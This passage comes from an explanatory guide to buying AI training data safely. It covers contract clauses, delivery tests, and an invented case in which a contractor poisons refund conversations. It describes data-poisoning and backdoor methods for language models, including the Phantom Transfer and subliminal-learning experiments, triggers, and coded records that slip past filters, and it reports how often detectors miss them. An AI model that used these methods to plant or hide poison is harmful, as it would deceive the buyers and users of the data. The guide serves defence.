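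The clause also has to stay in force long after delivery, because a contractor's dishonesty may take years to discover. By then, the supplier might have deleted the evidence.

> The Supplier shall keep the collection, payment, labelling and change records for seven years and give the Buyer copies within five days of a request.

The supplier should keep its records for at least as long as the buyer expects to use the model; seven years is only an example. Text logs are small, so storing them should cost little. Privacy law is a stronger reason to limit the period, since a supplier may have to delete personal details about its workers. The supplier can identify workers by contractor number in the main records, keep their names in a separate file, and delete the names earlier. The buyer should also take a copy of the main records at delivery, in case the supplier goes out of business.

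### Rejection and termination

A buyer that finds suspicious labels often can't prove that anyone planted them. If it had to prove tampering before rejecting a delivery, it would probably end up training on doubtful data or paying for data it couldn't use.

> The Buyer may reject a delivery within 45 days of the signed receipt if a file fails its hash check, a record lacks a contractor number, or the Buyer has reasonable grounds to suspect Tampering. The Buyer may end the contract immediately if the Supplier hides Tampering or knowingly gives false information.

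Tarnbrook may fear that the buyer will train on the conversations and then ask for its money back. The contract can require the buyer to confirm that it hasn't used a rejected delivery, and let an independent examiner decide whether the buyer's suspicion was reasonable. For less serious faults, such as missing contractor numbers, Tarnbrook should have a chance to correct the files first.

Payment terms make this right easier to enforce. If the company holds back a quarter of the price ($50,000) until the 45 days are over, Tarnbrook has a reason to answer questions quickly. The 45 days are also long enough for the outside specialist's 100 hours of relabelling.

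The contract should let the buyer keep a rejected delivery on an isolated system until any dispute over it is resolved. The NSA and its partners advise organisations not to store suspicious data, but a buyer who followed that advice literally would delete the evidence both parties need to find out what happened.

### Service levels

A service level is a measurable standard with a consequence for missing it. The levels below are illustrative figures for the example purchase. The last column gives the closest figure in the contract terms that the Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests for hospitals buying AI products.

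| Duty | Illustrative level | Consequence of missing it | Closest figure in the health-sector guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign deliveries | All 50 files | The final payment waits until Tarnbrook signs them | None |
| Number the contractors | All 50,000 conversations | Tarnbrook has five working days to correct the files, then the buyer may reject them | None |
| Report incidents | Within 48 hours of a suspicion | $2,000 for each day late | 24 to 48 hours in the list of terms; 2 hours for critical incidents and 24 for others in the sample wording |
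| Supply provenance records | Within five days of a request | The buyer may withhold any unpaid money | A blank for the parties to fill in |
| Announce a new source or method | 30 days before the change | The buyer may refuse the new data | 30 days for non-critical product updates |
| Allow an audit | Ten working days after a request, or two after an incident | The buyer may stop accepting deliveries | 30 days' notice |
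| Correct faults found in an audit | 30 days | The buyer may end the contract | 30 days |

The periods vary within the guide, and they suit a different kind of purchase, because a fault in a live hospital system can harm a patient within hours, while a training dataset may sit in storage for weeks. For the example purchase, 48 hours is reasonable. A company that trains on fresh data every night should ask for 24 hours or less, since 48 hours could include two more training runs.

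The guide's 30 days' notice of an audit would give a supplier plenty of time to tidy its files. A shorter notice period helps, but it is just as important for the buyer to choose which records to inspect on the day of the audit.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council also suggests a 5% credit for each 0.1% that a system's uptime falls below 99.9%. That works because both parties can measure uptime automatically. A payment for late incident notice is harder to enforce, because the supplier may be the only one who knows when it first suspected an incident. A large payment might encourage the supplier to say nothing, which is why the model wording allows immediate termination for hiding an incident. The lawyer should also check that local courts would enforce such payments, because some legal systems restrict contractual penalties.

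The contract should limit labelling errors for each contractor as well as for the whole delivery. If one contractor deliberately mislabels 90 conversations, the error rate across all 50,000 rises by only 0.18 percentage points, which nobody would notice. The rate for that contractor's own 1,250 conversations rises by 7.2 points. With a 5% limit for each contractor, the buyer would find the problem by relabelling all 1,250, but could miss it by checking only a small sample.

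The other levels in the table measure promptness or completeness. A supplier could meet them all, sign every file correctly and label every conversation with its contractor's number, and still deliver data that a dishonest contractor had poisoned.

### Published contract terms

A buyer can choose from several recognised contract templates, but most are for finished AI systems and contain little about poisoning.

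HITRUST, the US certification body, has the requirement that applies most directly to data suppliers. It requires an organisation's agreements with commercial providers of AI datasets to "clearly communicate" the organisation's AI security requirements. The rule also covers providers of models, software, computing infrastructure and AI-related services. Assessors examine the organisation's policies and procedures, read a sample of agreements, and confirm that agreements exist with all the providers. The organisation can rely on another company's assessment to meet the catalogue requirement, but not this one, because HITRUST treats the agreement as a joint responsibility.

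HITRUST prescribes no clause on poisoning and lets the buyer set the security requirements, so a buyer that required only encryption could apparently comply. To make the rule useful against poisoning, a buyer could adopt duties like those above as its written AI security requirements and attach them to each data contract. The rule covers "commercial" providers, so it doesn't appear to require an agreement with the volunteers who maintain a free dataset.

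The Health Sector Coordinating Council's contract terms are much more detailed, and several would work well in a data purchase. Vendors must disclose their data sources and announce changes to training data. They must also list their own suppliers, impose security and privacy duties on them, and tell the customer when those relationships change. The customer may reject particular subcontractors.

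The same guide tells hospitals to ask about data poisoning when they evaluate a vendor, but neither its list of contract terms nor its sample wording mentions poisoning. Its terms on training data mostly stop the vendor from training models on the hospital's patient records, rather than requiring the vendor to protect its training data from tampering. A model with a backdoor could meet all the service levels, most of which concern availability, support and accuracy.

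The European Commission supports model clauses for public bodies that buy AI systems. Its *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes the latest edition, from 2025, which has a full version for high-risk systems, a lighter one for other systems, and a commentary. The clauses are non-binding, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. Private companies can also adapt individual clauses, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU*.

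The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) include an article on training data. The supplier must manage the data's origin, collection, labelling and cleaning, and must ensure that the data is "to the best extent possible, free of errors". This promise is weaker than an absolute warranty but stronger than a warranty that covers only errors the supplier knows about. A supplier would probably break it by ignoring obvious signs of tampering, but probably not by missing a backdoor after making every reasonable effort.

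The data article focuses on bias, gaps and whether the data suits its purpose, and doesn't mention deliberate tampering. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* describes the article as designed to mitigate privacy risks, which seems too narrow, since only a small part of it concerns personal data. A separate article requires an appropriate level of cyber security and leaves the specific measures to an annex. A buyer could use that annex to require signed deliveries, change logs and tests for poisoning.

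Two other features are worth copying. The supplier must act immediately and inform the customer when it "has reason to consider" that the system breaks the contract, even if it isn't certain. The data duties also cover any data the supplier uses later during the contract that may affect the system, which would include new training data for an update.

A company buying only a dataset would have to rewrite the EU model clauses for AI procurement around the dataset. The clauses make the supplier of an AI system responsible for its data and assume that this supplier, or a subcontractor, has full access to that data. The official commentary may not help much. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the 2025 changes really minor and complains that the commentary gives little guidance on putting the clauses into practice or combining them with the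 rest of a contract.

Two other sets of clauses cover related subjects. SCL's *AI Clauses Project* (2023), from a UK association for technology law, offers a clause in which the supplier ensures that it has all the permissions and licences needed to train a model on its data. Its note tells drafters to consider provenance and to decide who will clean the data. The clause protects a buyer from using data unlawfully, but somebody could still poison a fully licensed dataset. The Australian government's clauses for buying AI align with the country's rules on privacy, cyber security and intellectual property, according to Hogan Lovells' *Australia’s Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*.

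| Published terms | Origin and quality of training data | Poisoning | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST | The buyer decides | The buyer decides | Having security requirements in every agreement |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council | Disclosure of sources and notice of changes | In the questions for vendors, but not in the contract terms | Patient privacy, availability and performance |
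| European Commission, high-risk version | Origin, labelling, errors and bias | Not in the data article; the parties can add measures in an annex | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| SCL, training data clause | Permissions, with provenance in the drafting note | Not in the clause | The right to use the data |

A buyer could therefore start with the European data article, add the health-sector guide's terms on subcontractors and audits, and write its own clauses on tampering, contractor numbers and signed files.

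### Standard licences that promise nothing

Many buyers never get to negotiate the contract. Tiedrich, Drexl and Kim (2022) interviewed companies, lawyers and licensing organisations for *Preliminary Report on Data and AI Model Licensing*, a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative. Some interviewees said that data providers commonly disclaim or limit their warranties and liability, including for the quality of the data. An earlier survey cited in the report found the same practice among companies that share data. Among companies that receive data, some considered liability case by case, while others often accepted data as provided, even with potential errors.

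The Montreal Data License, one of the standard forms in the report, supplies data "as is and as available" and excludes all warranties as far as the law permits. The Linux Foundation describes its CDLA-Permissive-2.0 licence as friendly to data providers and designed to limit their liability. Under such a licence, the user bears nearly all the risk of poisoning, because a provider that supplies data containing a backdoor has broken no promise about its quality.

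Disclaiming all liability is fair for free data. A university that publishes a dataset for free couldn't afford to guarantee every user's model, and would probably stop publishing if it had to. The same terms are harder to defend in a $200,000 licence. Tiedrich and colleagues recommend that standard terms include more balanced options alongside agreements that disclaim all liability. They also expect the outcome of individual negotiations to depend partly on the parties' bargaining power.

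A small buyer can still ask for things that are easy to provide and don't require the supplier to accept liability, such as a list of hashes, a description of the sources, contractor numbers and a named person to send incident notices. The buyer should have the supplier attach its answers to the order form, because many standard contracts state that earlier emails and conversations don't count, so a salesperson's reply may have no legal effect.

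Buying in stages gives the buyer some leverage without special contract terms. At $4 a conversation, the company could order 5,000 for $20,000, examine them, and order the rest only if the work is good. The buyer has to test later batches too, because a supplier may take more care with the trial. Several small companies could also negotiate together, perhaps through a trade association, if competition law allows it.

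If the supplier refuses even to provide hashes and describe its sources, the buyer should limit use of the data as strictly as it would for an anonymous upload, regardless of price.

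## Testing data on delivery, and what the tests miss

Tarnbrook Data, the invented supplier, delivers its 50 files on 2 November 2026, and the example contract gives the company 45 days to reject them. Testing during that time can expose careless work and crude tampering, but it is much weaker against poison designed to look normal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise in their supply-chain guide that preventing data risks often works better than detecting them (NCSC New Zealand's copy, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*). The tests are still worth doing because they are the company's last chance to find a fault while it can return the data.

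### From arrival to release

The cheap checks come first, so that nobody spends a week reading files that fail a one-second hash check.

| Step | What staff do | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quarantine | Put the files on an isolated system | Malicious code, before it reaches other machines | Anything that harms only a trained model |
| 2. Signature and hashes | Compare every file with the supplier's signed list | Changes made after the supplier wrote the list | Changes made earlier |
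| 3. Description | Count the records, labels, dates and contractor numbers | Missing, extra or substituted records | Altered records that fit the description |
| 4. Duplicates | Find exact and near-exact copies | One bad record repeated many times | Bad records that all differ |
| 5. Anomalies | Run filters for odd words, labels and patterns | Strange strings, or a contractor whose labels stand out | Triggers made of ordinary language |
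| 6. Sample | Read and relabel random records | Wrong labels and odd answers | Rare poison, and poison that looks right |
| 7. Trial training | Train a small model with and without the new data | Broad changes in behaviour | Backdoors whose triggers the testers never try |

The supply-chain guide recommends automatically scanning quarantined data for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and moving it to internal systems only after verifying "a base level of security". The guide doesn't define that level, so the company has to set its own pass marks in writing, preferably before the data arrives and people become impatient to use it.

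A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed. Suppose a contractor changes some labels on 12 October, Tarnbrook hashes the files on 1 November and the company checks them the next day. The hashes will match, and the signature will show that Tarnbrook made the list of hashes, but neither check can reveal the contractor's changes. If a hash doesn't match, the usual cause is an interrupted transfer, so the company should ask for a second copy before accusing anyone of tampering.

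In the third step, the company compares the files with their description in the contract. If one contractor's number appears on 1,900 conversations instead of about 1,250, or on work dated after the project ended, Tarnbrook needs to explain why.

Staff should remove duplicates because a model trained on ten copies of a poisoned conversation has ten chances to learn from it. They should first record where the copies came from, since fifty near-identical conversations about one obscure company are a reason to check their author more closely. They should also keep the original delivery unchanged and give the cleaned copy its own hash and catalogue entry.

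### How many records to read

If a share f of the records is poisoned, a record picked at random is clean with probability 1 − f. The chance that n such records are all clean is about (1 − f)^n, so the chance of picking at least one poisoned record is about 1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose 250 of Tarnbrook's 50,000 conversations, or 0.5%, are poisoned. If reviewers read 600 at random, the chance that they read at least one poisoned conversation is 1 − 0.995^600, or about 95%. At two minutes each, that takes 20 hours. But reviewers may read a poisoned conversation and notice nothing. If they recognise only one in five, the effective share falls to 0.1% and the chance of catching any falls to about 45%.

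| Poisoned records | Records in the dataset | Records read | Chance if reviewers recognise all poison | Chance if they recognise one in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50,000 | 600 | 95% | 45% |
| 250 | 50,000 | 2,000 | over 99% | 86% |
| 90 | 50,000 | 600 | 66% | 19% |
| 90 | 50,000 | 2,000 | 97% | 51% |
| 250 | 10 million | 10,000 | 22% | 5% |

The rows with 90 poisoned records are more realistic for this purchase, since 50 to 90 were enough in one fine-tuning experiment. In that case, the outside specialist checking 2,000 conversations would have roughly an even chance of noticing poison that is hard to recognise.

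Checking a random sample is close to useless for pretraining data. If 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, reviewers who recognise every poisoned document they read would still have to read about 120,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one. That would take one person more than two years.

A company can estimate its reviewers' recognition rate by slipping 20 made-up bad records into the review copy and counting how many they report. The estimate will probably be too high, because a real attacker will try harder to hide bad records than a colleague making test ones. The sample must also be random. If the files are in order of contractor number, reading the first 600 conversations checks only one contractor's work.

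### What anomaly filters find

HITRUST requires organisations to check data for unexpected values or patterns that could be malicious before using it for training, fine-tuning or retrieval, and to remove what they find. They may use statistics, manual inspection or automated tools. The requirement sets no minimum detection rate, so a company could comply with a filter that catches almost nothing.

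*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two common kinds of filter on poison that was easy to find. The first compares each word's frequency in the data with its frequency in a reference dataset. The second uses a language model as a judge to pick out suspicious themes, then removes the records that match them. Both caught every poisoned record in a standard test set where the trigger was a made-up word. On clean data, the word filter wrongly flagged 3.6% of records and the judge 7.8%.

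At the judge's false-alarm rate, the company would flag about 3,900 honest conversations while catching 250 poisoned ones, so only about one flagged conversation in 17 would be poisoned. Deleting all the flagged conversations would throw away about $15,500 worth of honest work.

The flags are more useful when the company counts them by contractor number. An honest contractor with 1,250 conversations would collect about 98 false flags. One who had planted all 250 poisoned conversations would collect about 328, which stands out even though no single flag is proof of poisoning. The company should then set aside all of that person's work, because removing only the flagged records, as the HITRUST wording suggests, would leave in any poison the filter had missed.

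### Trial training and the decision

In the seventh step, the company trains one small model on the data it already has and another on the same data plus Tarnbrook's, with identical settings, and gives both the same questions. Results vary between training runs, so the company should repeat each run with the data in a different random order. A difference between the two models' answers suggests that Tarnbrook's data had an effect only if it is larger than the differences between repeat runs on the same data.

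The supply-chain guide describes a more elaborate version called ensemble methods. Developers train several models on different datasets or subsets and investigate any whose results differ sharply from the rest. According to the guide, this takes more resources and may not be practical where the risk is lower. In the example purchase, the company could divide the contractors into four groups of ten and train four models, each leaving out one group. If three models share an odd behaviour and the fourth lacks it, the company would investigate the group left out of the fourth.

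None of these comparisons will reveal a backdoor unless a test question contains the trigger, but testers may not have to guess it exactly. Microsoft researchers found in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that partial or damaged triggers often work too. In some of their models, a single fragment was enough. It is therefore worth running the same question hundreds of times, with a different supplier, product or place name each time, and looking for any name that changes the answer.

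A trial on a small model can also miss harm that the data would do to a larger one. When Draganov and colleagues poisoned models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters with the same data, the attack worked for more of its targets in the larger models.

The owner and the security reviewer then decide together.

- If the hashes fail twice, or contractor numbers are missing and Tarnbrook can't supply them, they reject the delivery.
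- If the problem traces to one contractor, they remove all of that person's work, ask for replacements and repeat the tests.
- If the trial model behaves oddly and nobody can say why, the data stays in quarantine while Tarnbrook investigates, and they reject it before the 45 days run out.
- If nothing turns up, they approve the data and record which tests they ran, how many records people read and what the filters would have missed.

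The company should also keep the trial models. Detection methods are changing quickly, and a scanner released next year may find signs of poisoning in those models that today's tools can't.

### Text written by another company's model

Reading samples and filtering records both assume that poisoned text looks different from clean text. Experiments by Cloud and colleagues, published in 2025 and described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), showed that this isn't always true when a model wrote the text. They instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes named cats, although its training data never mentioned animals.

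The researchers called the effect subliminal learning. It appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect depends on the teacher and student starting as the same model. It almost vanished when the researchers trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o.

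Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by adjusting a small set of added values instead of the whole model. The paper deals with open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains models. Many companies fine-tune with LoRA, so the effect could still harm them even if this explanation is correct.

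Draganov and colleagues produced a version of the effect that crosses between unrelated models. Until then, the effect seemed to need matching models, so a company training a Gemma model could have worried less about buying text written by GPT-4.1.

#### The Phantom Transfer experiments

Their teacher models were Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and GPT-4.1. Each was instructed to feel warmly about a target and wrote short answers to 52,000 everyday requests, such as converting a temperature or planning a party. The four main targets were Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. The researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target, using about a hundred word patterns and then three passes by another model. The remaining data looked like examples for teaching a model to answer briefly.

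The researchers fine-tuned four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B) on the poisoned data and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite leader, country and so on. The models often named the target, even when a different company's model had written the text, while models trained on clean data almost never did. In one exception, GPT-4.1 couldn't produce an effective dataset in favour of Stalin.

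The researchers then tried 11 defences on the data before training. One was only a control that deleted 10% of the records at random. The others were:

- two versions of the word filter, one of them tuned on a clean copy of the same dataset
- two versions of the judge, one of which received a full description of the attack and its target
- paraphrasing, in which another model rewrote every answer
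- four statistical methods that convert each record into numbers and look for outliers or clusters
- a classifier trained on real poisoned examples from the same four targets

The filters and judges flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned records, about the same rate as for clean ones. The table shows how often two models named the target as their favourite after three of the defences. Gemma-3 generated the data.

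| Trained model and target | Random deletion | Judge that knew the attack | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
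| GPT-4.1 Mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing cut the rate by half or more in four of the eight cases, though in one case the rate went up. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from even the strongest defences marginal, which is fair for the judge but too harsh on paraphrasing. The classifier also stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini completely, but it failed against the other three targets, and no real buyer would have the examples needed to train it.

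The threat depends heavily on how much of the data one supplier writes. In the main experiments, every record was poisoned. When the researchers mixed poisoned and clean records, the attack's success depended on the share that was poisoned rather than the number, so 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Earlier research found the opposite for simple backdoors, which need only a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents. One of Tarnbrook's contractors, supplying 2.5% of the conversations, would be badly placed to use the method, but a supplier that generated all 50,000 with one model would be very well placed.

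The type of request mattered too. With 5,000 very open-ended requests, such as asking for a story, the trained model named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time with 5,000 moderately open-ended requests. The strength of the effect also varied between models for no obvious reason. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers after training on one poisoned dataset, but Catholicism in only 12% after training on another.

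The attack also worked in a version with a trigger. Half of that version's 50,000 records were poisoned, and Catholicism appeared much more often in the trained models' answers when the question mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped the attack.

These experiments changed only which person, country or religion a model says it prefers. Nobody has shown that the same method can plant a command or a habit of writing insecure code. The answers were all short, and the researchers didn't test reinforcement learning. They also didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poisoned records, though the records looked innocent to the researchers themselves. If reviewers can't recognise any of the poison, the sampling formula gives a zero chance of finding it, however many records they read.

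#### Buying generated text

Subliminal learning can happen by accident as well as through an attack. For example, a supplier may have given its model a cheerful sales persona for another client and forgotten to remove it. The buyer should therefore also ask for the full instructions the model had when it wrote the data.

Researchers have tried several remedies, with mixed results. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), replacing 5% to 20% of an untrusted model's text with text from a trusted one weakened the unwanted preference, but also the skills the text was supposed to teach. Naming the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts worked without weakening those skills, but only when the researchers named it precisely, which a buyer can't do for a preference it doesn't know about. Data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to particular training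 records, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it can't do so reliably enough to filter out subliminal learning.

The approach in *Defense via Consensus* (2026) needs no knowledge of the poison. A developer obtains several independently made datasets for the same task, trains a model on each, and builds each answer step by step from the consensus of the resulting models. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), this keeps a preference out of the answers when only a minority of the datasets carry it, but each model still learns whatever is in its own dataset. The developer also has to pay for several datasets instead of one.

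Most companies that need generated text would do better to avoid the problem by buying only the requests and having a model they choose write the answers under instructions they control. They would then depend on that model's developer, which they have probably had to trust anyway, and not on a supplier's private instructions. Where that isn't possible, limiting the share of training data from any one supplier's model is a sensible precaution, because the share strongly affected the results.

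### Harmless parts that combine

Checking records one at a time can also miss items that are harmful only in combination. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) demonstrated this in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, though with the files around a finished model rather than training data. They used a wrapper, which is a program that prepares prompts and formats answers, and a settings file that the wrapper reads. Each file looked innocent on its own, but together they made the wrapper alter answers after the model had written them, in tests on fifteen language and image-reading models.

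The word "poisoning" in the title could mislead a buyer of datasets, because Arif and colleagues state that the attack changes neither the training data nor the model. The attack also needs a secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper, which an outsider might struggle to arrange. The paper is relevant mainly when data is delivered with its own loading program and settings. The company should then hash and review those files as a set, or ask for the data in a plain format and use the company's own software to load it.

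The better evidence on training data comes from Davies and colleagues, whose work Draganov and colleagues described and partly rebuilt. Ordinary-looking variations in answers can carry a hidden code that a reviewer who judges each record separately won't see. In the rebuilt test, a judge removed all 1,035 coded records and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones, but it had a description of the attack and, unlike a buyer, the code itself.

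No experiment here tested whether harmless records from two different suppliers can combine into a backdoor, but it would be prudent to assume they can. The final trial model should therefore be trained on the full data mixture planned for the real model, even if each dataset has already passed its own trial.

### Checks on the trained model

Poisoned data can pass every check, so researchers have also looked for traces of poisoning in the trained model. The largest effort was TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the country's intelligence agencies. Competing teams built detectors, and the organisers tested them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models.

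*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches to detecting hidden behaviour in a model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is quick but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful but needs a lot of computing.

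The programme mostly measured success by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a round on language models, where the backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, four teams' detectors scored 1.0. When the organisers tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the lowest was about 0.5.

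The test covered only twelve models, and in another round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors reduced the typical score by less than 0.05. Still, the result matters because an attacker often doesn't need a reliable backdoor. Someone who can ask the refund assistant for money a hundred times will be satisfied if three of the requests succeed.

The contest also let teams tune their detectors on similar models already known to be clean or backdoored, which few companies can do. Many detectors were very sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained, though most teams adapted their methods to work with fewer examples. The programme didn't cover models much above seven billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" for which traditional detection is obsolete.

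False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models learn shortcuts that behave like backdoors. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, the model may label anything on grass a cow. A detector that flags this shortcut has found a real weakness, but not one that an attacker planted.

#### Newer detectors

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that detects backdoored models without knowing the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner gets a model to repeat pieces of its training data, then tests which pieces make its answers unusually predictable and draw its attention away from the rest of the prompt. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms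 on 13 clean ones.

That is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to show that the scanner's false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 1-in-18 chance of clearing all 13. Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, that it may miss other types of backdoor, and that it needs the model's files. A company that fine-tunes through another firm's online service therefore can't use it.

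The scanner would also fail on a model that hadn't memorised its poisoned training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this on their own backdoored model and found that only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

Their alternative is to train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the imitation fails. This tends to find prompts close to the trigger as well as the trigger itself. One test model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter, and milder remarks about the books also scored above normal. Across eight models with planted backdoors, ranking quality for the top ten groups of prompts ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect and random order gives about 0.02. The researchers had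 added a few trigger-related groups to the test prompts by hand. The method gives an auditor a list of prompts to investigate rather than a yes-or-no verdict, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Tested on | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four best TrojAI entries for language models | Reliable backdoors, then 12 models with less reliable ones | ROC-AUC of 1.0, then as low as about 0.5 | Included in the ROC-AUC |
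| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | 41 backdoored and 13 clean models | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Imitation method of Haselhorst and colleagues | Eight models with planted backdoors, among others | Ranking quality of 0.30 to 0.80 | No rate |
| *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), which compares answers with a known baseline | Answers from one backdoored model | 92.5% accuracy | None |

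The last of these describes itself as production-ready, but testing on one backdoored model isn't enough to support that claim. Its list of future work includes testing on other models and on at least 1,000 answers.

Checking a model by ordinary questioning takes fewer resources, and it sometimes works. Draganov and colleagues tested a model whose preference for Reagan needed no trigger. When they asked about its favourite things, a judge found something odd in every test, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger.

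Unlike most of these researchers, the company with the 50,000 conversations has two models that differ only in Tarnbrook's data, because it trained its own trial models. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing a model's internal calculations before and after fine-tuning, which requires a pair like this.

### Abrupt changes and silent backdoors

Tests on delivery can't establish for certain whether data has been poisoned, so the company will also monitor the model in service. One rule of thumb is that gradual changes in its performance are natural drift, as customers and products change, while abrupt changes suggest an attack.

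The rule is reasonable for poison that makes a model worse at everything, but it fails for a backdoor, which barely changes average performance. Suppose the email filter with the Quillmere Freight backdoor handles 10,000 messages a day and an attacker sends five frauds that mention the name. Even if all five get through, the error rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points, too little to distinguish from normal daily variation. The backdoor also arrives with a new version of the model, when people expect the model's behaviour to change.

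An attack can also be gradual. A group of accounts that nudges user ratings for months will produce the slow movement that the rule treats as harmless. A product launch or a change in the law, on the other hand, can alter a model's results overnight without any attack. An abrupt change is a good reason to investigate, but a steady graph doesn't rule out poisoning.

Checking individual requests is more promising than watching averages, because a trigger changes the model's internal calculations when it appears. A probe is a simple formula that turns those calculations into a warning score. Reese and colleagues used examples of the trigger to train probes on backdoors in 40 language models, and got a median ROC-AUC of 0.993. The average was 0.998 where the planted reply came straight after the trigger, but fell to 0.865 where the reply could come anywhere later. *Understanding AI from the Inside*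 (2026) describes an earlier experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose probes scored above 0.99 despite being trained without examples of either the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, however, and the probes might work less well on an attacker's.

A company without the staff to build probes can compare its two models instead. It can run each refund request through both the assistant and a version trained without Tarnbrook's conversations, and send the request to an employee whenever only the assistant approves it. The second version will make more ordinary mistakes, so the employee will spend some time on false alarms. But if a backdoor in the purchased data makes the assistant approve a refund, the request will still go to an employee unless the second version, which never learned from that data, approves it too.

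## Responding to a poisoned source and recovering the cost

Suppose that in March 2027 the employee who reviews disputed refunds notices that the assistant keeps approving requests that the version trained without Tarnbrook's conversations would refuse, and that all these requests mention a courier called Oxmoor Parcels. The employee has stopped the recent refunds, but the assistant had been issuing refunds unchecked since January, before the company began comparing the two models in February.

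The refund requests could be a coincidence, since a bad courier would also cause a lot of them. The company should still act as if someone has poisoned the data, because a few days' inconvenience from a false alarm is better than continuing to lose money through a real backdoor.

### The first few days

Any member of the security team can suspend the catalogue entry, which stops further training on the conversations. Suspension doesn't change models already trained on them, so the company also has to restrict the assistant. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to suspend an AI system if the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of keeping it running, and to use fallback procedures for critical work. The assistant can keep answering questions about opening hours as long as an employee approves every refund.

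Staff should preserve the evidence before repairing anything. They need the untouched delivery, the signed list of hashes, the signed receipt, the assistant's model files, the record of its training run, and its past requests and answers. Many systems delete old logs automatically, so someone has to switch that off on the first day.

Lineage records then show which models need attention.

| Model | Connection with the conversations | What the company does |
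|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant | Fine-tuned on all 50,000 | Has employees approve every refund |
| Four trial models | Each learned from 30 of the 40 contractors | Keeps them as evidence |
| Call summariser | Learned from 20,000 of the assistant's answers | Returns to the previous version |
| Drafting tool | None | Leaves it running |

The summariser is easy to overlook because it was never trained on a Tarnbrook file. The catalogue entry prohibited using the conversations to train other models but didn't cover the assistant's answers.

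The company can use the trial models to help find the culprit. When it asks each model about refunds for Oxmoor Parcels deliveries, only one refuses the doubtful requests. The company then searches the work of the ten contractors left out of that model's training and finds 90 suspicious conversations about the courier, all marked with contractor 23's number.

The company should tell Tarnbrook immediately, since Tarnbrook's other customers may have bought the same contractor's work. It should also tell its insurer, because late notice can give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim. It should tell its own customers if the model lost them money or exposed their information.

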